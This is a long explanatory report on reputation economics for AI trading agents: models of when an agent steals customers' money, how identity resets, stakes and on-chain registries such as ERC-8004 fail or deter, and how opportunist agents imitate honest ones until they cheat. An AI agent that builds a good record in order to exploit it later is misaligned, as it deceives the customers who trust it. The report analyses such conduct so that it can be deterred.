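The agent maximises its discounted lifetime profit. To find the best course at every possible record, Gatta and colleagues use a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position by the values of the positions that can follow it. Let V(F, M) be the most that an agent with score F and depth M can earn over its lifetime. Leaving out the deposit that a marketplace might require, V(F, M) is the larger of

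theft: θv(F, M) − κ + δV(record after re-entry)

and

honesty: fv(F, M) − cost of effort + δV(record after honest work),

with effort at its most profitable level.

Both lines add today's income to δ times the value of the record the agent will hold tomorrow. V appears on both sides because the agent will face the same choice again. Since δ is below 1, exactly one V satisfies the equation at every record. Gatta and colleagues find V by starting from zero at every record and repeatedly recomputing it from the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ, and they stop when the values change by less than one part in a trillion.

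V provably never falls as the score or the depth rises, so a better reputation is always worth at least as much to the agent as a worse one. But a better reputation doesn't necessarily make the agent more honest, because it also raises the value of theft. The temptation to steal is the value of theft minus the value of honesty, and this difference can rise or fall as reputation improves.

### Which grows faster, the loss or the loot?

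The answer is simplest when records change very slowly. In the limiting case, an honest agent's record and volume stay constant. The agent makes no effort because effort can't improve its score. Honesty is then worth fv/(1 − δ), the discounted value of earning the same fee income every period.

Consider what happens if the volume is one unit larger. The value of honesty rises by f/(1 − δ), and the value of theft rises by θ. Theft gains more if θ is larger than f/(1 − δ), or equivalently if

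θ(1 − δ) − f > 0.

If this expression is positive, the temptation to steal grows with reputation, so the most trusted agents are the most dangerous. If it is negative, a better reputation makes an agent safer. A larger δ or a higher fee lowers the expression, and a larger stealable share raises it. Gatta and colleagues prove that reputation still affects temptation in the same direction when records change slowly enough and the expression is not too close to zero.

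Shapiro's rule gives the same result. The fee f is the seller's premium on each unit of business, and θ − f is the one-time gain from stealing that unit. The rule requires the premium to be at least r times the gain, so f ≥ r(θ − f), which is equivalent to θ(1 − δ) − f ≤ 0. An agent therefore grows more tempted as it grows more trusted exactly when its fee is below the premium the rule requires.

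An agent with too low a fee may still be honest while it is small. The re-entry cost κ doesn't depend on volume, so theft isn't worthwhile when there is little to take. The agent can serve its first customers well for a long time and steal only once its reputation has brought in enough business. Its honest record up to then would be genuine but wouldn't be evidence that it will stay honest as its volume grows.

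### How sensitive is the result to patience?

Gatta and colleagues use a stealable share of θ = 0.7, a fee of f = 0.06 and a re-entry cost of 0.05 in their numerical work. An agent that re-enters has a score and depth of 0.01 each, and so a volume of 0.01. They do not report the figures in this part, which this report calculated by putting those values into their slow-record formula with no deposit.

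When δ = 0.90 and an agent is at the maximum volume of 1, honesty is worth 0.06/0.10 = 0.600. Theft brings in 0.70 immediately, minus 0.05 for re-entry, plus about 0.005 from the small business the agent can run afterwards. The total is about 0.655, so the agent steals. The table repeats the comparison for a smaller agent and for a slightly higher δ.

| Volume | δ | Value of honesty | Value of theft |
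|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| 0.3 | 0.925 | 0.240 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.657 |

Raising the discount factor δ from 0.900 to 0.925 adds a third to the value of honesty but almost nothing to the value of theft, because the agent receives most of the gain from theft today. The large agent therefore switches from theft to honesty.

In general, when θ(1 − δ) − f is positive, theft pays if the volume is above

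[(1 − δ)κ − δf × 0.01] / [θ(1 − δ) − f],

where 0.01 is the volume after re-entry. The next table gives this threshold for several values of δ. The last column shows how much of the square of possible scores and depths lies above it, a measure that Gatta and colleagues also use.

| δ | Theft pays above a volume of | Share of possible records where theft pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic agent) | 0.08 | 96% |
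| 0.80 | 0.12 | 93% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 48% |
| 0.905 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 0.91 | never | 0% |
| 0.925 | never | 0% |

Patience has little effect until δ is close to 0.9, where it becomes almost decisive. At δ = 0.909, theft becomes unprofitable even for the largest agent. The expression θ(1 − δ) − f changes sign at δ = 0.914. Between those two values, temptation still rises with reputation, but never enough to make theft profitable.

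Few agents that deal with customers every day would be impatient or short-lived enough to have a discount factor (δ) as low as 0.909. Even with a 1% chance of being replaced each day, the daily trader has a δ of about 0.99, so on these numbers it would never steal.

That reassuring result depends on a high fee, because the critical discount factor, roughly 1 − f/θ, rises as the fee f falls. It is about 0.97 with a 2% fee and about 0.993 with a 0.5% fee. At the lower fee, the daily trader would steal once its volume passed about 0.21. Price competition between agents could therefore undo the incentive to be honest, as it does in Klein and Leffler's market.

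Whether honesty pays also depends on how long the agent holds its customers' money. Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief can take at most one period's volume. Suppose an agent holds each payment for 30 days and earns its 6% fee on each day's new business. It could steal 70% of thirty days' volume at once, or 21 times a single day's volume. The critical discount factor would be about 1 − 0.06/21 = 0.997, and the daily trader's discount factor would be below that. Paying out customers' money faster would lower the critical value without any change in the agent's patience.

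### How far to trust these thresholds

Gatta and colleagues chose the parameter values as illustrations and did not estimate them from a real market. They leave it to later work to compare the model with data on agents' jobs, payments and ratings. The sharp switch near 0.91 is specific to these values.

The slow-record formula is also accurate only when records change slowly. Gatta and colleagues checked it by solving the full Bellman equation for records that change at different speeds. When each period's feedback has a weight of 0.1%, an old score takes nearly 700 periods to lose half its influence, and the formula's boundary between honesty and theft almost coincides with the full solution's. The gap between the two boundaries grows as the weight rises through 1% and 10% to 20%, and temptation no longer consistently rises or falls as reputation improves.

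The formula probably overstates how attractive honesty is for agents with strong records. In the limiting case, a thief that re-enters the market stays at a volume of 0.01 permanently, but when records change faster, it can rebuild its business and perhaps steal again. The formula also leaves out the effort an honest agent would need to keep a high score.

Feedback in the model is deterministic. The score moves by the average effect of many ratings, so an honest agent never loses business to an unlucky run of bad reviews. Such false alarms made cooperation harder in the dataset swap, and they could well have a similar effect here. Theft in the model also always damages the agent's record in the next period.

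Klein and Leffler's customers work out what the seller will do and refuse to pay a price at which it would cheat. The customers in the model of Gatta and colleagues are also simpler than this. Their volume depends only on the agent's record, so they keep sending business to an agent that is about to cheat them. At δ = 0.90, customers who understood the agent's position could protect themselves by never entrusting it with a combined volume above about 0.4. A marketplace could also protect them by limiting how much any one agent may hold.

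In all three models, the agent's aims stay the same throughout, and its record matters only because customers reward a good one. Customers do not use the record to judge what kind of agent they are dealing with.

### Careless work by agents that do not steal

An agent that never steals can still do its work badly. Gatta and colleagues assume that the agent is always honest and ask how much effort it will choose. In their model, effort raises today's costs and improves the score in later periods but has no effect on today's income, so a myopic agent would make no effort.

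In the model, an agent's effort falls or stays the same as its score rises, because each improvement in the score attracts less new business than the one before. With the square-root formula and a depth of 0.5, raising the score by 0.01 adds 0.0050 to volume for an agent at 0.5, but only 0.0037 for an agent at 0.9. The agent with the better score therefore gains less from further effort and loses less by letting its quality slip.

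Depth of record has the opposite effect, because customers respond more to a change in the score when more evidence supports it. At a score of 0.5, raising the score by 0.01 adds 0.0022 to volume if the depth is 0.1, and 0.0067 if the depth is 0.9. Effort is therefore more worthwhile for an established agent than for a newcomer with the same score.

The results on effort and theft can give a customer reasons to choose different agents. Between two agents with equal scores, the one with the deeper record has more reason to do careful work. But if the fee is too low for the agent's patience, so that θ(1 − δ) − f is positive, the deeper record also brings it closer to the volume at which theft becomes profitable. The result on effort doesn't apply beyond that volume, because it assumes an agent that never steals.

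## What if the agent can start again under a new name?

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cheats can't return under a new name, but an AI agent often can. In an identity reset, the agent's owner opens another account, runs the same program on it and starts taking orders again. The bad record stays on the abandoned account, while the owner keeps the money from cheating. A bad record therefore deters cheating only to the extent that the owner would lose by starting again.

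### Newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (1999; journal version 2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation players can sustain when they can freely change names. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. A lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Players don't discount future payoffs, so the chance of staying, 1 − α, acts as the discount factor δ. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but they can't tell a veteran with a new name from a newcomer.

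If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. A cheat gains 1 today and, if it is still playing, loses 2 tomorrow when its partner defects, so cheating has no expected gain as long as α is at most 1/2. A cheat that can freely change its name comes back as a newcomer, its next partner cooperates, and it can collect 2 in every period.

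The players could instead all agree to defect forever once anybody cheats. But in a large population, somebody will defect in almost every period, out of malice or by mistake, so cooperation would soon collapse.

In a sturdier arrangement, a newcomer cooperates when it meets a veteran, but the veteran may defect. A veteran that cheats and changes its name is treated as a newcomer again. Suppose 10% of players leave each period and newcomers replace them. As a newcomer, the cheat loses 2 if it meets a veteran that defects. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the extra 1 it would have gained as a veteran. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and the cheat has a 90% chance of staying long enough to incur it. To outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating, veterans need to defect against newcomers only in a random 58% of periods, since 0.58 × 0.9 × 1.9 is about 1. In general, the share of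 periods is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)], where α is the fraction of players who leave each period.

Each time a newcomer pays dues, it loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1. The average payoff therefore falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Players who leave each period | Periods in which newcomers pay dues | Fall in average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

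The loss is between half a unit and one unit per player over a lifetime, so it matters most where players come and go quickly. It falls on honest newcomers because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which veterans defect against newcomers. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new name. Defecting against newcomers creates this gap with the least total loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. Giving newcomers only small jobs at first also makes starting again less attractive, but it is less efficient because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

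People have developed similar customs without the theory. On eBay, sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

Shapiro's new translation agent also pays dues, by losing 6 on its first job. An established agent that cheats and returns under a new name loses 6 again. That loss cancels out its future premiums, so it does no better than if it had left the market.

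### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead of letting veterans mistreat newcomers. It could share the money among the players or give it to charity, so the fee wouldn't be wasted. But one fee may not suit everybody. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, 10% of players leave each period, and a rich player feels a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich player from cheating and re-entering. The poor player expects to earn only 10 over its lifetime, so it would stay out.

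Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies a single name for use in one community or market. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method of signing a name without seeing it, so the intermediary doesn't know which name belongs to whom. Other players cooperate with anyone who has a certified name and hasn't just cheated, and defect against everyone else. Honest newcomers no longer have to put up with established players defecting against them at first.

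The scheme fails if people can borrow their friends' identities to get extra names. Someone also has to decide how much of the internet a single name should cover. Wider coverage makes a bad record harder to escape, but also lets strangers connect activities that a person would rather keep separate.

### What a thief keeps

Gatta and colleagues compare a thief that restarts with a nearly empty record to one in a market where it keeps its old name and the theft counts as one period of very bad feedback.

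Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.9 in a market where each period's feedback has a weight of 10%. If it steals and keeps its name, its score falls to 0.81, its depth barely changes, and its volume of business drops only from 0.90 to about 0.86. If it has to restart, its volume drops to 0.01.

Forced restart should therefore deter more theft. Gatta and colleagues proved this for agents with established records, assuming that any given record is worth the same in both markets. The values would actually differ, so they also solved the full Bellman equation for each market separately. Theft was generally worthwhile for fewer of the possible records when the agent had to restart.

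This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick's view that fresh starts weaken discipline, because the two papers compare a restart with different alternatives. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the alternative is a fixed name that exposes the cheat to punishment. In Gatta and colleagues' paper, it is an old name that keeps most of its value after a theft. A restart is harsher than one bad rating and milder than permanent exclusion. If re-entry is cheap, a marketplace can't impose a penalty harsher than a restart, because the agent will drop the name. If the penalty is milder than a restart, the agent will keep the name.

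How much an agent loses by restarting also depends on how fast a newcomer can build a record. Under Gatta and colleagues' formulas, depth rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in 23 periods if new evidence has a weight of 10%, but takes more than 2,200 periods if the weight is 0.1%.

### Stakes that a thief forfeits

A stake can deter theft even if names are worthless. The agent locks up money before it starts work and forfeits it if it steals, and changing its name won't get the money back.

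Gatta and colleagues set the stake at a share s of the agent's volume. A thief then gains θ − s per unit of volume, down from θ. Honest agents also pay, because they could have used the locked capital elsewhere. If this opportunity cost is a per unit of stake in each period, honest income falls from f to f − as per unit of volume. In the slow-record limit, the stake adds a last term to the expression that is positive when temptation rises with reputation:

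θ(1 − δ) − f + s[a − (1 − δ)].

The effect of the stake on this slope changes sign at a = 1 − δ. Each unit of stake costs a thief 1, once, while it costs an honest agent a in every period, which is worth a/(1 − δ) in total. A larger stake therefore makes reputation a better safeguard when a is below 1 − δ, because the thief loses more, and a weaker one when a is above 1 − δ, because the honest agent loses more.

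For example, the agent with a volume of 1 and δ = 0.90 steals if there is no stake. A stake of 10% with a = 0.03 lowers the value of theft from 0.655 to 0.555 but the value of honesty only from 0.600 to 0.570, so the agent stays honest.

For the agent that trades daily and has a 1% chance of replacement each day, 1 − δ is about 0.0103. If its capital could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a is less than 0.0003 per day. The stake then costs a thief about forty times as much as it costs an honest agent. This ratio falls if the agent could earn much more by lending or trading with the money. Gatta and colleagues suggest requiring stakes to be made in assets that have few other uses, or paying interest on the stakes.

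In the slow-record limit, even an expensive stake never makes theft profitable at a record where honesty was the better choice, though it can make a large agent more tempted to steal. This holds because Gatta and colleagues assume a is below the fee f. If a is also above 1 − δ, the fee is high enough that large agents strongly prefer honesty, and the stake removes only part of honesty's advantage. A stake that cost more than the whole fee might reverse the result, but they leave that case for later work.

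However, stakes can reduce quality. A better score still brings in more business, but each unit of business earns less after the cost of the stake, so honest agents put in the same effort or less. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

Somebody must also decide when an agent has forfeited its stake. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback of bonds compared with entry fees, which need no central authority to judge misconduct. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, every thief loses its stake and no honest agent does, but a real judge would sometimes let a thief keep its stake or take an honest agent's.

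### What is an AI agent's name?

A person with three accounts is still one person, whom a court can fine or a marketplace can ban. It is less obvious what counts as one AI agent, so a marketplace could attach the record to any of the following.

| Record attached to | How the owner can escape a bad record | What can change without changing the name |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet (a payment address) | Create another wallet | The program behind it |
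| A registered account | Register again | The program, the wallet and, if the account is for sale, the owner |
| A deployed copy of the program | Delete it and launch another | Its instructions and tools |
| A model version | Switch to another model | The owner and the task |
| A developer's brand | Build a new brand | Every agent sold under it |

An agent's record deters cheating only if it affects the income of someone who both profits from the cheating and can prevent it, usually the owner or developer. A record attached to a model version is a weak deterrent because thousands of unrelated owners may use the same model, and an owner who cheats bears only a small part of the damage to the model's reputation.

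A brand is a stronger deterrent than a single agent's name because it is expensive to replace and covers many agents. A firm that runs fifty agents under one brand could lose the future income of all fifty if one of them steals. But the advantage of covering many agents disappears if the firm steals through all fifty at once.

An agent's name can deter its owner from misconduct, but customers may learn little from it about the program. The owner can keep the same brand and wallet while replacing the language model that does the work. Customers need to know about that change to predict the quality of the next job, even if the same owner would still bear the consequences of any misconduct.

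### Agent registries on Ethereum

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The standard has an identity registry, a reputation registry for customers' feedback and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. In the August 2025 draft, an agent's identity was a number linked to a web domain and a blockchain address.

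The design had changed by the time the identity and reputation registries went live on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in use, where each agent is a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file that describes the agent and its services, and the registry records a wallet for the agent's payments. *AgentValve* (October 2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard.

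An agent's name under ERC-8004 is therefore a tradable account. An AI developer objected in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread that the agent's signature did not include the underlying language model, which can greatly affect how the agent behaves. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposal for verifying agents, defines an AI agent as autonomous software identified by an ERC-8004 token. Another Ethereum proposal, ERC-8217, would bind an agent's registration to a second token, so that whoever buys the second token gains control of the registration.

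Tokens have already changed owners often. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. They belonged to only 394 wallets, and Liu counted 1,961 ownership transfers in about the first two weeks. Many transfers may be harmless. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents on Base, another blockchain, and passed on 6,909 of them. But a buyer can take over a good record that somebody else earned.

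Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers whose activity suggested that one party controlled several accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
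| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry prevents an owner from rating its own agent, but the owner can do so from another wallet. At the median price, a hundred perfect ratings would cost $5.50 on Ethereum and 27 cents on Base. *AgentValve* reports that more than 98% of ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Newcomers' dues deter cheating because the benefit goes to strangers, so an owner that can create a new agent's record from its own wallets gives up almost nothing when it starts again.

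Fake ratings can also destroy a good record. The registry accepts extremely large negative ratings, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single one of about −155,000 would cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to 0. An owner has less reason to protect a record that a rival can ruin for a few cents.

These results apply to the simple average of all ratings. The standard warns against using this average and relies on customers to choose which reviewers to count. Choosing reviewers would help if customers knew which ones to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist. The validation registry, which could provide independent evidence, was not live on any of the three blockchains. De Rossi and colleagues leave the forfeiture of validators' stakes to other protocols.

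An agent can also easily leave a bad record behind by registering on another blockchain. Agents declare their own links between registrations, and nobody verifies them, so an owner can omit an account with poor ratings. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* would let anyone set up a separate registry, such as one for a curated collection of agents. More registries would give cheats more places to start again, unless curators checked who owned each agent and shared what they found.

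*AgentValve* limits the influence of duplicate accounts. Honest agents decide how much trust to extend to others, and an owner can't increase that total by creating more accounts that vouch for each other.

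## Does a good record show that an agent will go on behaving well?

In the models so far, customers respond to a bad record by leaving, paying less or sending less work. They can also treat a record as evidence about the agent itself. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines reputation as the market's updated belief about an agent's type, given a history that may include past results, reviews and test scores. A type is any lasting trait of the agent that customers care about but can't see.

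Suppose there are two types of agent. A committed agent is honest no matter how much it could gain by cheating. An opportunist maximises its own income and knows that customers are trying to work out which type it is.

### How an opportunist imitates an honest agent

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson studied a firm that meets a fixed number of would-be competitors one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the firm more than making room for it, so by backward induction it should never fight. But if competitors think there is even a slight chance that the firm enjoys fighting, an ordinary firm will fight too, to maintain that belief.

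The same reasoning works for honesty. Suppose an AI agent will do exactly 20 jobs, each for a new customer who can see how all the earlier jobs went. The agent earns 1 from an honest job and 2 from cheating, and it doesn't discount future earnings. A customer gains 1 from honest work and loses 1 from being cheated, so it hires the agent only if honest work is at least 50% likely. At the start, customers think there is a 10% chance that the agent is committed to honesty.

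An opportunist cheats on the last job, so the last customer hires only if it thinks the probability that the agent is committed is at least 1/2. If customers already think so with two jobs left, the opportunist is honest on the first, because it can earn 1 now and then 2 by cheating the last customer.

If the belief is below 1/2, the opportunist has to randomise between honest work and cheating. If it were certain to be honest, honest work would leave the belief unchanged and the last customer would not hire. If it were certain to cheat, honest work would prove commitment, so the opportunist would do better by imitating a committed agent. In equilibrium, it is honest just often enough that honest work raises the belief to exactly 1/2. The last customer is then indifferent between hiring and not hiring, and hires half the time, which makes the opportunist indifferent between honesty and cheating.

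By the same argument, customers hire if their belief is at least 1/4 with two jobs left, 1/8 with three and 1/16 with four. The table shows what happens while the agent's record stays clean.

| Jobs left | Belief that the agent is committed | Chance that the customer hires | Chance that an opportunist is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
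| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

After 16 honest jobs, a customer should still think there is only a 10% chance that the agent is committed, because an opportunist would also have done all 16 honestly. The record becomes informative only once it includes jobs on which an opportunist might have cheated. Even after 19 honest jobs, the customer should put the chance at no more than 50%.

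Even a small chance that the agent is committed is enough to produce this imitation. Kreps and Wilson find that if the chance is one in a thousand, an opportunist is certain to imitate a committed agent while more than ten rounds remain. The opportunist's patience matters more than this chance. In the example, an opportunist with a discount factor δ below 1/2 would cheat on its first job, and customers who foresaw this would never hire it.

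The result also depends on what customers conclude if they are cheated in the first 16 jobs. Neither type is expected to cheat that early, so Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does not determine what customers should then believe. Kreps and Wilson assume that they would be sure they faced an opportunist. If customers instead treated early cheating as a mistake, the opportunist would have less reason to stay honest.

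Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, extended the idea to two partners who meet repeatedly. If one of them sees a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, the number of rounds in which either side defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs of the dataset swap and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, by their formula an opportunist is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. At a 1% chance, the threshold is 802 rounds. They note that these bounds are loose, so imitation may last much closer to the end.

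Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can last until near the end even if the partner knows that it faces an opportunist, as long as the opportunist isn't sure that the partner knows. The opportunist then pretends to be cooperative and the partner pretends to believe it, which benefits both.

Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. They report that players' responses strongly support the theory's prediction.

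### What a patient agent can be sure of earning

Customers can come to trust an opportunist if it is patient enough. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that such an agent can be sure of nearly the income it would get if it could publicly commit to the conduct of its choice. Its customers must be short-lived, each caring only about its own purchase, and must see some chance that the agent is committed to that conduct. The result holds in every Nash equilibrium, so it narrows the range of possible outcomes much more than the folk theorem does.

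Suppose the agent chooses the quality of its work before it learns whether the customer wants a large job or a small one, and everyone later sees the quality. Customers order a large job, worth 1 to an honest agent, if they think honest work is at least 50% likely. Small jobs earn nothing. Customers again start out believing there is a 10% chance that the agent is committed to honest work.

Whenever a customer thinks honest work is less than 50% likely and then sees it, Bayes's rule more than doubles the probability that the agent is committed, from 10% to over 20%, then over 40%, then over 80%. It can't double a fourth time, so at most three customers will ever withhold a large job from an agent that is always honest. Even if those are its first three customers, the agent earns at least 7.29 out of a possible 10 at δ = 0.9, and 97 out of 100 at δ = 0.99. An opportunist could also choose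 to be honest every time, so in equilibrium it must earn at least these amounts.

The guarantee covers the agent's payoff, but we can infer little from it about the agent's conduct. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture for MIT students, Wolitzky (2024) points out that the agent need not be honest in every equilibrium. It may have found a strategy with a higher payoff.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent sees the size of the order before choosing its quality. A customer who has seen only small jobs then has no evidence about whether the agent is always honest or honest only on small jobs. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when different strategies are observationally equivalent in this way.

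*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) raises another problem, which is that the players' actions may end the game for good before customers have had time to learn. An agent that its owner would withdraw after two bad weeks can't count on income that begins in the third week.

### How good reputations wear out

Customers often see only the outcome of an agent's work, which is an unreliable sign of how careful the agent was. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that under such noise an opportunist's reputation for commitment eventually disappears. As *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) restates the result, a player can keep a permanent reputation for an action only if that action is part of a Nash equilibrium of the game played once. Honesty in the dataset swap is not part of such an equilibrium, so a reputation for it can't be permanent under these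 conditions.

Wolitzky's intuition is that after a long run of good results, customers will put one bad result down to luck. The opportunist can then cheat once with almost no damage to its reputation, so it does. It may cheat rarely, but it never stops altogether, and over a long enough record the bad results become too frequent to be luck.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee of high income, because most of the value of a discounted income comes from the early periods. At δ = 0.99, the first 100 periods make up 63% of the value of a steady income. The agent can earn nearly the full amount in those periods and lose its reputation long afterwards. The theorem implies that the agent will eventually lose its reputation but doesn't give a time, so the loss may matter little for an agent that operates for a year.

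Reputation can recover if something keeps customers uncertain about the agent's type. Wolitzky describes work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) in which that type is redrawn with a small probability each period, so customers can never be sure that an agent that was an opportunist last year still is one. Frequent model updates might have this effect on an AI agent, but they would also make its good record a less reliable guide to its future behaviour.

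When customers can see only an agent's recent conduct, an opportunist may cheat just when its record looks best. In Liu and Skrzypacz's (2014) model of this situation, an opportunist gains more by cheating when customers trust it more. Trust rises gradually after each cheat. Once the visible record is completely clean, the opportunist always cheats, and the cycle starts again. Records limited to recent conduct are common. For example, eBay was computing sellers' scores from the past six months' ratings when Pei (2019) described the practice in *Trust and Betrayals*.

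Özdoğan and Barlo found that an overseer's reputation can be an exception to the result that reputations wear out. In their model, a regulator can catch misconduct only by paying for an audit, and it may or may not be committed to auditing. Once short-lived agents believe it probably is committed, they behave well, and then nothing happens that could reveal whether it is still auditing. A patient regulator can therefore stop auditing and keep its reputation permanently. But if it faces one long-lived, patient agent that occasionally tries a little misconduct, that agent eventually discovers that the regulator has stopped auditing, and the good behaviour does not last.

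### Honest most of the time

Perhaps every real seller can be tempted, and the committed agent is only a convenient assumption. In Pei's model, a patient seller faces impatient customers. Every type of seller would gain by betraying a customer who trusts it, and the types differ only in how much good work costs them.

Pei studies the equilibria in which the seller earns the most. In these equilibria, no type of seller behaves the same way after every history, not even one for which good work costs nothing extra. The seller mixes good work with betrayals, and customers tolerate the betrayals because good work is frequent enough to make trusting worthwhile. If a customer loses twice as much from a betrayal as it gains from good work, the break-even rate is two good jobs in three. Pei proves that every type except those with the highest and lowest costs must settle at the break-even rate in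 the long run.

In the equilibria Pei constructs, a seller's reputation is how strongly customers believe that it is the type with the lowest cost. It rises after good work and falls after bad. Higher-cost sellers randomise between good and bad work until their reputation is nearly perfect, always betray the next customer, and then rebuild. Other equilibria exist, including some in which customers never trust the seller, and Pei's approach does not rule them out. Still, the ones he constructs show that a rating of 67% could be the deliberate choice of a patient agent that is able to do better.

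### Hiring an agent that is probably bad

Baghirov and Giritligil (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, tested how people behave when they hire an agent whose aims probably conflict with theirs. Eighty people took part online, half as employers and half as agents. Employers knew that one agent in ten was good, but not which ones.

Each game lasted up to three periods. In each period, the employer decided whether to keep hiring the agent. If it did, the computer picked green or blue at random, and the agent saw the colour and chose one. The employer and a good agent each gained 10 points if the agent's choice matched the computer's and lost 20 if it did not. A bad agent gained 10 for choosing blue and lost 20 for choosing green, whatever the computer had picked. The employer saw both the computer's colour and the agent's afterwards.

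When the computer picked green, a bad agent lost 20 points by being honest instead of gaining 10 by lying. Baghirov and Giritligil varied how fast the stakes grew. With equal stakes, the agent could recover at most 20 points in the two later periods, which was never enough to make up the 30-point difference. If the stakes tripled each period, the agent could recover exactly 30 points in the second period alone.

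The table shows how often bad agents were honest in the first period when the computer picked green. The last column comes from applying Bayes's rule to the observed rates.

| Stakes in the three periods | Predicted honesty of bad agents | Observed honesty | Chance that an honest agent was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 10% | 53% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 22% | 32% | 26% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 89% | 49% | 18% |
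| 1, 4, 16 | 89% | 81% | 12% |

Rising stakes made bad agents behave better early on, as the theory predicts. They work much like a higher δ because more of the total stakes are still to come after the first period (95% with the steepest schedule, compared with 67% with equal stakes). But an employer could learn less from good behaviour when bad agents had more reason to behave well.

After an honest first period with green, the employers put the chance that the agent was good at 43% on average. Their estimate did not fall when the stakes rose more steeply, although the true chance under the steepest schedule was about 12%.

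In the last period, no bad agent was honest when honesty would have lowered its own payoff. That period carried a third of the total stakes under the equal schedule and 76% under the steepest. Employers also did little to deter betrayal. They rehired the agent in 65% of the cases where it had just exposed itself as bad by choosing blue when green had come up. Some employers seem to have gambled that blue would come up next, in which case even a bad agent would serve them well.

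Starting small still helped employers. Baghirov and Giritligil simulated payoffs from the strategies people had used, and employers earned significantly more when stakes doubled or quadrupled than when they stayed the same. Tripling should have been best in theory, but it gave no significant gain until the researchers excluded people with extreme attitudes to risk. Even in theory, an employer who triples the stakes can expect only about 7% of what an agent known to be good would bring.

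### Agents with a career to build

Customers may be more worried about an agent's ability than its honesty. Bengt Holmström (1999) studied workers whose ability nobody knows, including the workers themselves. Pay depends on employers' estimates of ability, so workers put in extra effort to look more able. Employers expect this and aren't fooled, but they would underestimate the ability of a worker who slacked. Economists call this incentive career concerns. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) describes it as arising from learning in the labour market, in contrast to incentives written into a contract.

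Career concerns weaken as an agent's record grows. Suppose ability and luck vary equally, so that the market's estimate of the agent's ability after n jobs is the average of n results and one initial guess. Improving the first result by 1 raises the estimate by 1/2 at the next job, 1/3 at the one after, and so on. The same improvement on the twentieth job raises it by only 1/21, then 1/22. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the extra future pay is worth about 1.56 for the first job and 0.32 for the twentieth.

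In the model of Gatta and colleagues, by contrast, a deeper record makes effort more worthwhile. Which model fits AI agents better depends largely on how marketplaces compute ratings. If old results soon drop out, an agent must keep performing well to keep a good rating.

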